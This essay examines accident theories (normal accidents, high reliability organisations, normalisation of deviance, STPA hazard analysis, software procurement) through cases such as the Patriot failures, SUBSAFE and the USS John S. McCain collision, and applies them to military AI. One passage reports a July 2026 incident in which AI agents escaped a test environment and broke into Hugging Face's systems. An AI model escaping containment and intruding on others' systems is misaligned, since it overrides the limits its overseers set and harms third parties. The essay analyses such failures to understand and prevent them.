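so the backup helps only if *r* is smaller than *p*(1 − *q*). With a main safeguard that fails once in a thousand times and a backup that fails once in ten, the backup prevents nine accidents in every ten thousand demands. It is worth having if it causes fewer than nine. If engineers first improve the main safeguard to one failure in 100,000, the same backup prevents only nine accidents in a million. In a system that is already very safe, then, even a rare side effect can cancel the benefit of another layer. This matters for nuclear weapons, where the permitted risks are tiny and nobody can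 measure *r* directly.

Perrow overstates his case if he means that every safety measure adds complexity. Dulac and colleagues point out that engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that might interfere with one another, or shape two plugs so that nobody can swap them. The weak link in a modern American warhead is an added part, but it works by failing early in a fire, without anyone having to notice the fire or respond to it.

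### Mistaken beliefs that seemed reasonable

Downer accepts Perrow's argument and adds another kind of accident that he considers unavoidable. In April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore away from an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant died, and the pilots managed to land. In Perrow's terms this was a component failure, caused by metal fatigue. Perrow regards such accidents as preventable, but Downer disagrees.

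Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels surrounded by straps, so that a tear would open one panel, release the air pressure and stop. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time.

To test these beliefs, Boeing drove 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin opened safely. It then pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as planned for the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old and flew in salt air, and salt water had seeped between badly glued sheets of metal. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches.

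Downer calls an accident epistemic when it happens because a technical assumption turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to believe it. Engineers have to simplify the world to test anything, and they use the theory they are testing to choose what to leave out. An epistemic accident will probably recur until somebody finds the false belief, whereas a chance combination of faults like the one at Three Mile Island probably never will. In 1954 metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners within four months, and investigators worked out only after the second loss that the square windows were concentrating the stress.

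Epistemic accidents are most likely where a design goes well beyond past experience. Downer attributes the safety of airliners partly to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from hundreds of crashes. Armed forces often want a weapon because it is new, and may own only a few and seldom fire them. They also cannot learn about nuclear detonation by having accidents.

It is harder to show that no amount of diligence would have caught the false belief. American investigators called Aloha's maintenance programme deficient. The airline said it had followed the rules, and Downer argues that real maintenance always looks messy up close. But the industry already knew that faults in some early 737 fuselages caused the skin to crack. Sandia's engineers also learned from testing components, rather than from an accidental detonation, that their assumptions about fire were false. A deliberate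 search can find some reasonable but false beliefs, though nobody can know how many remain.

The French theorist Paul Virilio made the broader claim that each technology creates its own kind of accident, so that whoever invented the ship also invented the shipwreck. The American philosopher Douglas Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology* (1999), criticised Virilio's account of technology as one-sided because it dwells on destruction and neglects what people gain from machines, including democratic uses of them. The claim is also too general to be much use to an armed force, because it applies equally to a bicycle and an early-warning network. Perrow, by contrast, gives reasons to worry more about the network.

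### Autonomous weapons and AI

John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems at a UNIDIR event in 2014. In 2016 UNIDIR published a fuller argument that autonomous weapons will probably be complex and tightly coupled, or will operate inside larger systems that are.

Much of the complexity comes from machine learning. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical settings acquired in training, and even the people who run it can't fully follow the logic it has learned. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how such a system would behave and that the methods for inspecting one were crude. Operators also can't see how a system's parts are interacting when it is out of contact, as an underwater drone or a stealthy aircraft may have to be for long periods.

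Opposing sides' machines may also interact. Scharre and others point to "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs react to one another and cause financial markets to fall suddenly. Opposing weapons could escalate a clash in a similar way, and their designers would be even less able to anticipate it because neither side would show the other its software.

UNIDIR expects tight coupling partly because machines act faster than people can intervene. It also describes machine-learning systems as tightly coupled because many of them rely on a single opaque network, but this confuses complexity with tight coupling, which Perrow treats as separate properties. A network that nobody can follow is complex, and whether it is tightly coupled depends on what happens to its output. Software that labels photographs is loosely coupled if an analyst has until the next day to check its results, but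 tightly coupled if it is connected to a gun.

Human supervision is the usual answer to these worries. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that many military AI systems will remain prone to normal accidents, and that promises of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate. UNIDIR reaches a similar conclusion about teams of people and machines. A supervisor in effect adds redundancy, but a supervisor who sees only what the machine displays may share its errors.

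More recent writers on AI have adopted Perrow's diagnosis, but not always his pessimism. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates risks that follow a simple causal chain from those that arise through feedback and cascades. It recommends ordinary risk management for the first kind and analysis of the whole system for the second. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) accepts that failure is normal system behaviour, but treats dangerous states as ones engineers can design out or recover from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment must explain which interactions they mean. Warnings about autonomous weapons often don't explain this, so their use of "complex" may mean little more than "hard to understand".

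### How well the theory stands up

Perrow himself says that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. This is a problem for UNIDIR, which cites Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles as evidence that complex, tightly coupled systems fail despite careful design and training.

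Even the accident at Three Mile Island can also be read as a result of poor safety practice. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), staff at the plant had handled minor faults with improvised workarounds for years, until these became standard practice. A presidential commission blamed the way the regulator and the industry had approached safety. Perrow concedes that people throughout the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but argues that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. Testing that claim requires evidence from systems whose operators did try hard. Sagan looked for it in the history of American nuclear command and judged that Perrow's theory fitted better than its rival.

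Downer replies that Perrow never claimed most accidents were of this kind. Perrow called them "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common. If the theory describes a small class of accidents that no organisation can prevent, researchers can still work on preventing the others. Critics such as Andrew Hopkins complain that the theory is little help in preventing accidents. Downer thinks that knowing some accidents are unpreventable is valuable in itself, because it may persuade people not to build certain systems.

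Classifying systems is a more serious problem, because researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow treated both as matters of degree and placed systems on his chart by judgement. Researchers on high reliability organisations have described aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex and tightly coupled, and cited their good safety records as evidence against his theory. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are loosely coupled, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and carriers can delay or divert them. They may be right, but if analysts decide how tightly coupled a system is only after seeing its safety record, no record could count against the theory.

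Events can reveal how tightly systems are coupled when nobody has measured it. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed to handle the date, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, including those who worried about normal accidents. He also cites Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and found support for his theory. Armed forces would need similar measurements for weapons before they could use his chart to choose between two designs.

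They would also need to know how often accidents happen. Perrow's book says plainly that "normal" is "not a statement of frequency", and compares an accident to death, which is normal for everybody but happens to each person only once. If the annual chance of a serious accident is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

The chance of at least one accident in *T* years approaches certainty for any annual probability *p* above zero if *T* is large enough. But over a weapon's thirty-year service life, an annual chance of one in a thousand gives about a 3 per cent chance of an accident, and one in 100,000 gives about 0.03 per cent. An accident is "inevitable" in the long run with either weapon, but a government might reasonably accept the second and reject the first. The argument from inevitability therefore doesn't show that engineers are wrong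 to aim for a negligible risk, but it does give reason to doubt their estimate of that risk, because they can't assign a probability to an interaction that nobody has thought of.

Perrow answers that rarity is little comfort when one accident could kill thousands. A clean record may also be partly due to luck. After a toxic gas release killed thousands in Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. They did less harm because some other condition was missing, such as wind blowing towards people or a crowded neighbourhood nearby.

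Perrow thinks some dangerous systems can be made safer. Air traffic controllers reduced the coupling in their system with separation rules and narrow routes, and jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced. He would abandon or sharply cut back systems that could cause a catastrophe, or redesign them with simpler interactions and more slack. For a weapon, slack usually means time, so adding it to an automated defence against fast missiles would give up some of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

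## The view that disciplined organisations can prevent accidents

Perrow doubted that any organisation could fully combine central control with local discretion, but crews on US aircraft carriers seemed to manage it. The American researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts went to sea with them in the 1980s. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on the carriers, which the researchers were studying alongside air traffic control and an electricity grid. All three organisations ran complex and dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. High reliability theory, which grew out of this research, attributes such records to the way people work together.

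### What the researchers saw on aircraft carriers

An aircraft carrier launches and recovers jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors are about twenty years old, and almost the whole crew is replaced about every forty months.

The researchers had expected officers to run the ship by formal orders, but during flying rank mattered much less than they had supposed. Trouble on the deck develops too fast for a sailor to ask permission, so even the most junior sailor has a duty to halt flight operations if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often praise him in public if he was right. The usual hierarchy still settles disputes that the crew can't resolve themselves. One senior officer described these arrangements as "overlays" on the formal organisation, which the crew adopt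 at different times for different tasks. This partly answers Perrow, because the crew switch between central control and local discretion as needed.

The crew also check one another's work. When a jet lands, its hook catches a cable connected to braking engines below the deck, which sailors must set for each aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, so one team's mistake doesn't affect the other engines. The control tower could still give every team the same wrong setting, so the Navy has extra checks there, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for anything unusual.

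By April 1987 the carrier USS Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million engine settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million. This is good evidence that people can provide useful redundancy if the Navy keeps one person's mistake from causing another's. But there was no record of errors that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell whether the teams seldom made mistakes or made many that others caught.

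Training never stops. Officers learn their current job while teaching their juniors and preparing for their next post. Written procedures mostly list past errors to avoid, so sailors learn how the whole ship works from experienced petty officers and from practice at sea. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

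The researchers were guests of the Navy and described their conclusions as preliminary. They also chose organisations with good records, so their work can't show how often organisations with the same habits still have accidents. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, cautions that the original studies covered only parts of larger organisations. A carrier's flight deck may not be typical of the rest of the ship, let alone of the Navy.

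### Submarines before and after 1963

The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard in April 1963. According to a US Naval Institute article, the officers who planned Thresher's last deep dive had no experience of deep-diving submarines, and no senior leader reviewed their plan. Another article from the institute argues that SUBSAFE could have prevented the disaster.

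Under SUBSAFE, inspectors check every safety-critical part of a submarine at installation and at each later inspection or repair. The paperwork makes it possible to trace a piece of metal to the quarry it came from. If a part does not meet its specification, someone must correct it or an authorised official must approve it before the boat can operate.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) quotes Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who told Congress in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, but had since lost none with a SUBSAFE certificate. Scharre also writes that the Navy had not lost "a single submarine" in over half a century, which is wrong. The Department of Defense counts one loss since the programme began, USS Scorpion, which did not have a certificate. The earlier total is also less exact than it looks, because some boats sank in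 shipyards and the Navy raised others and returned them to service, as the naval historian Cox (2018) notes in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about twenty submarines in the 59 years to 2022. Crediting SUBSAFE with the whole difference would be unfair, because the earlier period included two world wars and much cruder boats. But even if peace and better technology alone had cut the rate to a quarter, the Navy would still have expected about five losses, with a roughly 4 per cent chance of no more than one. SUBSAFE therefore probably reduced losses, though nobody can say by how much. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, notes that investigators of the space shuttle Columbia's loss in 2003 named it as one of only three programmes that NASA could copy.

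SUBSAFE does not prevent every kind of submarine accident. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022), a shipbuilder's message to its workers, cites as a source of pride three certified submarines that came home after serious collisions at sea. Their hulls survived, but the certified equipment had not prevented the crews from hitting something.

In 2001 another American submarine, USS Greeneville, struck a Japanese ship while surfacing. According to APSF (2003), a patient safety newsletter, two of the submarine's crew did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to, and the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. The Navy cannot certify that a sailor will challenge his captain in the way it can inspect and certify a valve.

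### Five principles

In 1999 the organisation researchers Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised this research in five principles. The computer scientist Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists them for people who build and use AI:

- *Preoccupation with failure.* People study near misses, and worry that a long run without accidents means they have stopped looking hard enough. In a 2019 lecture reported by DVIDS, an American military news service, Sullivan said that engineers have to "pick them apart" to find related problems.
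- *Reluctance to simplify interpretations.* People with different backgrounds offer competing explanations of an event. On carriers, young officers bring new ideas and older petty officers defend what has worked, so even standard procedures get repeated scrutiny.
- *Sensitivity to operations.* A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what is going on. In a carrier's combat centre, several people are "just watching" other people's work, even on quiet days.
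- *Commitment to resilience.* Teams practise dealing with surprises. Most carrier officers know several jobs besides their own and could take over in an emergency.
- *Under-specification of structures.* Decisions go to the people with the relevant knowledge. Officers from many units argue out the next day's flying among themselves and go to a superior only when they are stuck.

### Aegis and Patriot

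In *Army of None*, Scharre uses the theory to explain why American sailors and soldiers handled automated air defences so differently. He visited the Navy's training centre for Aegis, the computer system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons, and contrasts what he saw there with the Army Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Officers and senior sailors on an Aegis ship draft the rules for automated firing months before they deploy. They might let the computer fire by itself at cruise missiles, which give little warning, but require a person to approve any shot at an aircraft. When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew turn the rules on while a hardware switch cuts power to the weapons, so they can see whether anything in the area would have made the system fire. Only the captain, or an officer on watch with the captain's written authority, can activate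 the rules with the weapons powered. By contrast, a Patriot crew in 2003 had a handful of modes, whose rules other people had written years before.

The people making the decisions also differed in experience. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, had served for eighteen years before he commanded an Aegis ship. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision in the first Patriot shooting.

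Galluch's sailors demonstrated a series of simulated shots. Even in the automatic mode, an officer kept a hand on the key that disabled firing, and turned it to stop further shots as soon as the missile launched. Firing manually took less than a minute, so the crew had little reason to use the automatic mode unless an attack was too large for the ten or twelve people on watch.

The Army found it hard to work this way, according to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led its three-year review of the Patriot shootings. He told Scharre that the Army judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they kept ready, so a commander who made training harder might look worse. Easy exercises led the Army to overestimate its crews' skill. Aegis crews used their equipment every day at sea and got regular feedback, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watched their screens. The Army also failed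 to act on warnings. Scharre cites a Pentagon task force that was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment after it performed poorly in many exercises.

The comparison is good evidence that organisation matters, but it shows the Patriot's problems better than it shows Aegis's safety. Scharre watched a demonstration by an experienced captain at a training centre. The Navy had also become more cautious after the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Scharre counts almost thirty years without a similar incident, but Aegis ships spent most of that time at peace and had few chances to fire at the wrong aircraft. The Patriot crews fired eleven times in a war with thousands of friendly aircraft overhead. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in the Red Sea.

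### Dietterich's proposals for AI

Dietterich argues that an AI system and the people around it should form a single high reliability organisation. The AI would watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, the crew's behaviour and the surroundings. It would send each problem to the person best able to handle it, and combine several different models in case one was badly wrong. However, models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly urges armed forces to judge how well people and machines work together, as well as how reliable the model is.

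Dietterich would also have the AI look for overconfidence and complacency in the crew, and give it the power to halt operations. Junior sailors on aircraft carriers already have that power. But an enemy who learned what triggered a halt could cause one to disarm a ship under attack. In his short note, Dietterich reports no test of these ideas.

His most useful proposal is to keep AI out of any setting where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. He gives the example of the South Wales police, who used face recognition at fifteen public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, about ten for every correct match. The police might use the software safely if staff checked each match. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, would have no time to check. An armed force could apply the same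 test before buying a system by asking who would check its output and how long they would have.

### Whether war and AI supply the right conditions

Technology on aircraft carriers changed slowly enough for crews to master it. In the 1980s sailors still logged data from advanced radars with grease pencils, and crews changed a proven method only after some unit had documented an improvement at sea. Larger changes, such as the move to jets, took years of learning on the job. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet Navy to need several rounds of preparation, each lasting two or three years, before its new carrier came close to Western performance, and they thought some sailors would probably die in the process.

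Each update to a learned system can change its behaviour. Suppose that a target-recognition program makes a particular mistake once in a thousand uses, and its developers replace it after each crew has used it a hundred times. Each crew has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the mistake before the new version arrives. If fifty crews share their reports, the chance that at least one of them sees it rises above 99 per cent. Open reporting is therefore even more valuable for frequently updated AI than for a flight deck, but somebody has to collect the reports quickly and check whether the next version has the same fault.

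Combat is harder to practise than flying. A carrier's crew know within seconds whether a landing has worked, and they may see more than a hundred in a day. An air-defence crew may go years without firing at a real target, and may not find out for some time what they hit. The crew of the Vincennes were in a gun battle with Iranian boats when a fighter and an airliner took off from the same airport, and their daily routine had not prepared them for that.

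War also uses up the time and money that safety depends on. Rochlin and colleagues accepted that a navy at war has to take risks to get ships where it needs them, and noted that even in peacetime the US Navy was slow to admit it was not ready. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that successful commercial AI systems rely on supportive institutions that war may not provide.

Scharre adds that high reliability organisations in peacetime face no enemy trying to defeat their safeguards. They also depend on people who can improvise, and a fully autonomous weapon has nobody present to do so. He knows of no complex machine that has achieved high reliability by itself. He concludes, as Sagan did about nuclear forces, that good procedures can't eliminate accidents.

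### How violations become routine

Even a careful organisation can lose its discipline so gradually that its members don't notice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had found and recorded erosion of the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. NASA managers overruled them. By then, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was dangerous, when its supporters should have had to prove it was safe.

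Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetition they regard the departure as normal. They need not be reckless or dishonest. The managers and engineers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

They mistakenly treated a short run of luck as proof of safety. If a fault destroys one flight in 25, ten flights in a row still have about a two-in-three chance of coming back safely. The Army seems to have made a similar mistake in tolerating the Patriot's poor friend-or-foe equipment, because nobody dies when a battery "fires" at a friendly aircraft in an exercise.

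In September 2026 *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argued that the companies building advanced AI are vulnerable to the same drift. The paper, by Emilio Barkett and three co-authors, identifies four causes. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success makes people overconfident. Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers grow too close to the organisations they oversee. For example, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American regulator, and the aircraft crashed in 2018 and again in 2019.

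Barkett and his co-authors see all four causes in AI companies. They point to commercial and national competition, and to companies that treat good test scores and trouble-free releases as evidence of safety. They also cite safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that products came first, and safety policies that the companies write and enforce themselves. Their most recent example is OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

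These facts show that AI companies work in conditions where standards could slip, but not that their standards have slipped. The Hugging Face incident proves that containment failed, but it would count as normalisation only if staff had seen smaller escapes before and learned to accept them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* acknowledges that it is mainly conceptual and has no "smoking gun". Its historical cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations drift in this way and then correct themselves. The paper also concedes that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage.

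The paper proposes testing the claim by comparing successive versions of the companies' published safety policies. If the companies are learning, their rules should change after new safety findings, and often become stricter. If they are drifting, their rules should loosen when a competitor gets ahead.

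## The view that accidents are built in during design and procurement

Before a crew receives a weapon, its designers and buyers have decided what it does, what its screens show and which known faults remain. Even a disciplined crew can change little of this. Nancy Leveson, one of the MIT engineers who criticised Perrow, therefore looks for the causes of accidents in specification and design, while Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks for them in how the US military buys software.

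### Software that works as specified

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. People, computers and organisations all control parts of a system, and the system is safe if together they keep its behaviour within safe limits. An accident happens when a necessary limit is missing or isn't enforced, whether or not a part breaks.

Every error in software is a design error, because a program has no physical parts that can corrode or wear out. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson studied five space missions that went wrong in the late 1990s and found that in most of them the components did what their specifications required.

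Engineers had known about the false leg signal that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, but the written requirements did not mention it, so the programmers did not account for it. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its guidance computer and the backup both received the same unexpected value and shut down. The designers had planned only for random hardware faults, which a backup computer can protect against.

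In April 1999 a Titan rocket put Milstar, an American military communications satellite, into a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong number in the flight software. On launch day the rocket was turning with the Earth, but the software reported no rotation, and nobody had the job of checking that reading. The programme office considered the software "mature, stable" and had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994.

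Leveson shares Perrow's worries about complexity and redundancy, but she is more hopeful because she thinks engineers can look for missing controls before anyone builds the system.

### Hazard analysis for an armed drone

Leveson's method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for engineers using it on a real project for the first time, and *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) divides it into four steps. Suppose an air force wants a drone that must not release a weapon outside a set area.

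The analysts begin by naming the loss, which is death or injury among people outside the area, and the hazard that could lead to it. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, define a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the drone, the hazard is a weapon heading for a point outside the area. The analysts must also decide where the system ends. If they include only the aircraft, they will miss the staff who draw the area on a map and load it into the drone.

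Next they draw the control structure. A commander sets the area, staff load it, an operator approves an attack, and the flight computer sends the release command to the weapon rack. The structure also includes feedback. Satellite navigation gives the computer the drone's position, which the ground station shows to the operator. Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction* that each controller acts on a "process model", a picture of the situation built partly from this feedback. The computer's model includes the drone's position, height and speed, and the boundary of the area.

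In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when giving it, or withholding it, would create a hazard. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* applies these questions to the doors of a train. The analysts also consider commands that come too early or too late. For the drone, the answers might include:

| Command | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Release the weapon | The computer gives it when the weapon would land outside the area |
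| Release the weapon | The computer gives it without knowing where the drone is |
| Cancel the attack | The operator withholds it after the commander has shrunk the area |
| Load a new area | The staff give it too late, after the operator has approved an attack |

The first row shows how software can meet its specification and still kill the wrong people. Suppose the only requirement is that the drone must not release a weapon while it is outside the area. An unguided bomb dropped from 3,000 metres takes about 25 seconds to fall. If the drone is flying at 50 metres a second, the bomb travels about 1.2 kilometres forward, ignoring air resistance. If the drone releases the bomb 500 metres inside the boundary while flying towards it, the bomb lands about 700 metres outside.

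The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could arise. An enemy might send false navigation signals that give the computer the wrong position. The staff might load yesterday's area, or enter a height in feet when the software uses metres. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a similar confusion of units. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the problems the method can help engineers anticipate.

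The analysts then turn these scenarios into requirements. The computer must calculate where the weapon will land. It must refuse to release the weapon if its position is too uncertain to rule out a hit beyond the boundary, and it must show the operator which area it is using. Changing the design on paper is much cheaper than changing a finished drone.

However, STPA doesn't estimate how likely each accident is, which the Pentagon's safety standard requires. It also can't prove that the analysts have thought of everything. Thomas developed a more formal version of the last step partly because beginners got stuck and partly so that reviewers could find gaps. In the INCOSE slides, the method's supporters claim that STPA finds every scenario that traditional analysis finds, as well as others.

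### Operators who arrive too late

Even a thorough safety analysis is of little use if the analysts don't know how crews will use the equipment. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that American procurement often keeps this knowledge from designers. Under the traditional "waterfall" model, officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the software, and operators try it only near the end. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage, so under this model most are made before operators can comment on them.

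He expects this to cause accidents in three ways. One is that designers produce confusing screens and controls. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who later reviewed the Patriot shootings, told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already paid for it, so soldiers had to use it.

Designers also miss hazards that would be obvious to someone who knew how crews worked. Even when operators report a fault, it may remain because redesign would cost too much or take too long.

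According to Ding, established contractors have little reason to give up a model that protects their contracts, and many senior procurement officials have worked with it throughout their careers. Accident boards seldom challenge them, because serving officers usually staff the boards and do not want to implicate senior officials.

Ding calls his explanation software development lifecycle theory. He presents it as an addition to Perrow's theory and high reliability theory, because procurement can explain why a force owns a complex, tightly coupled system, or why a crew can't manage it. His four cases are the Vincennes shootdown, the 2003 Patriot fratricides, a collision at sea and an airlift.

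### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the propellers from a touch-screen station. The captain ordered a second sailor to take over the propellers at another station. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), by the civilian National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what followed.

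While the crew were transferring control of the propellers to another station, a crew member accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought it had failed. The two propellers were also pushing unequally. The destroyer turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

The steering system was in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. Ding writes that the captain had grown used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. High reliability theorists value experienced people who know when to depart from the usual procedure, but here departing from it made the ship more dangerous.

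Other evidence points to the design. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The people running the modernisation project had not consulted the Navy's specialists in designing equipment for human use. The Navy announced the contract for the system in 2008 but did not survey crews until after the collision. The crews "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. Professional Mariner reported that the Navy planned to start replacing the touch screens with such controls in summer 2020.

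The NTSB's conclusions support Ding only in part. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reproduces the agency's finding that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors". But the NTSB named the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Only one of its seven recommendations concerns design principles for future systems. Ding's point about officers protecting procurement officials can't explain why the NTSB emphasized oversight over design, because the agency is not part of the military.

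Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* likewise lists the design as one of eight factors, alongside training and fatigue. ProPublica reported, in an investigation republished by gCaptain, that the system had operated for years without a major incident and that the Navy found nobody had clearly told crews about its "known vulnerabilities". The design made the mistake more likely, but better-trained and better-rested sailors might well have avoided it or recovered in time.

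### Software for the Kabul airlift

Ding's fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. Kessel Run develops software in short cycles and has users try it throughout. Kessel Run replaced a programme that the Air Force had awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006 and that still had little contact with users a decade later.

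The tool had to handle far more flights than its designers had planned for, and it began having trouble loading. Engineers made several fixes within 12 hours. They tested the changes in a separate copy while liaison officers found out what the planners needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, said such quick repairs would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

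This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because the tool did break down and nobody can know how the older programme's software would have performed. Ding points out that it was a single mission. A mistake might have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers, which is serious but much less serious than a wrongly fired missile. He also doubts that continuous updating without fixed requirements would suit nuclear command and control.

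### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

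Raytheon originally designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected crews to move it every few hours. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, as one-third does in decimals, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* gives the resulting error as about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second. There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the total error was

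0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from a window around that point, called the range gate. Since a Scud covers more than a kilometre and a half every second, even a small timing error moved the window a long way. The GAO calculated the shift for different running times:

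| Hours since restart | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was five times as large. The last row is based on a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere the GAO gives a speed of about 1,680 metres a second, which would reduce the shift to roughly 575 metres and still leave the Scud far outside the window.

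Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* points out that rounding alone doesn't explain the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, which it finds by subtracting one pulse's time from the other's. If both times contain nearly the same error, the subtraction removes almost all of it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

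But when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles for the Gulf conflict, they added a more accurate way of converting the time to only some of the roughly half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The rounding error had been almost harmless until then, but the computer now subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full error of a third of a second remained.

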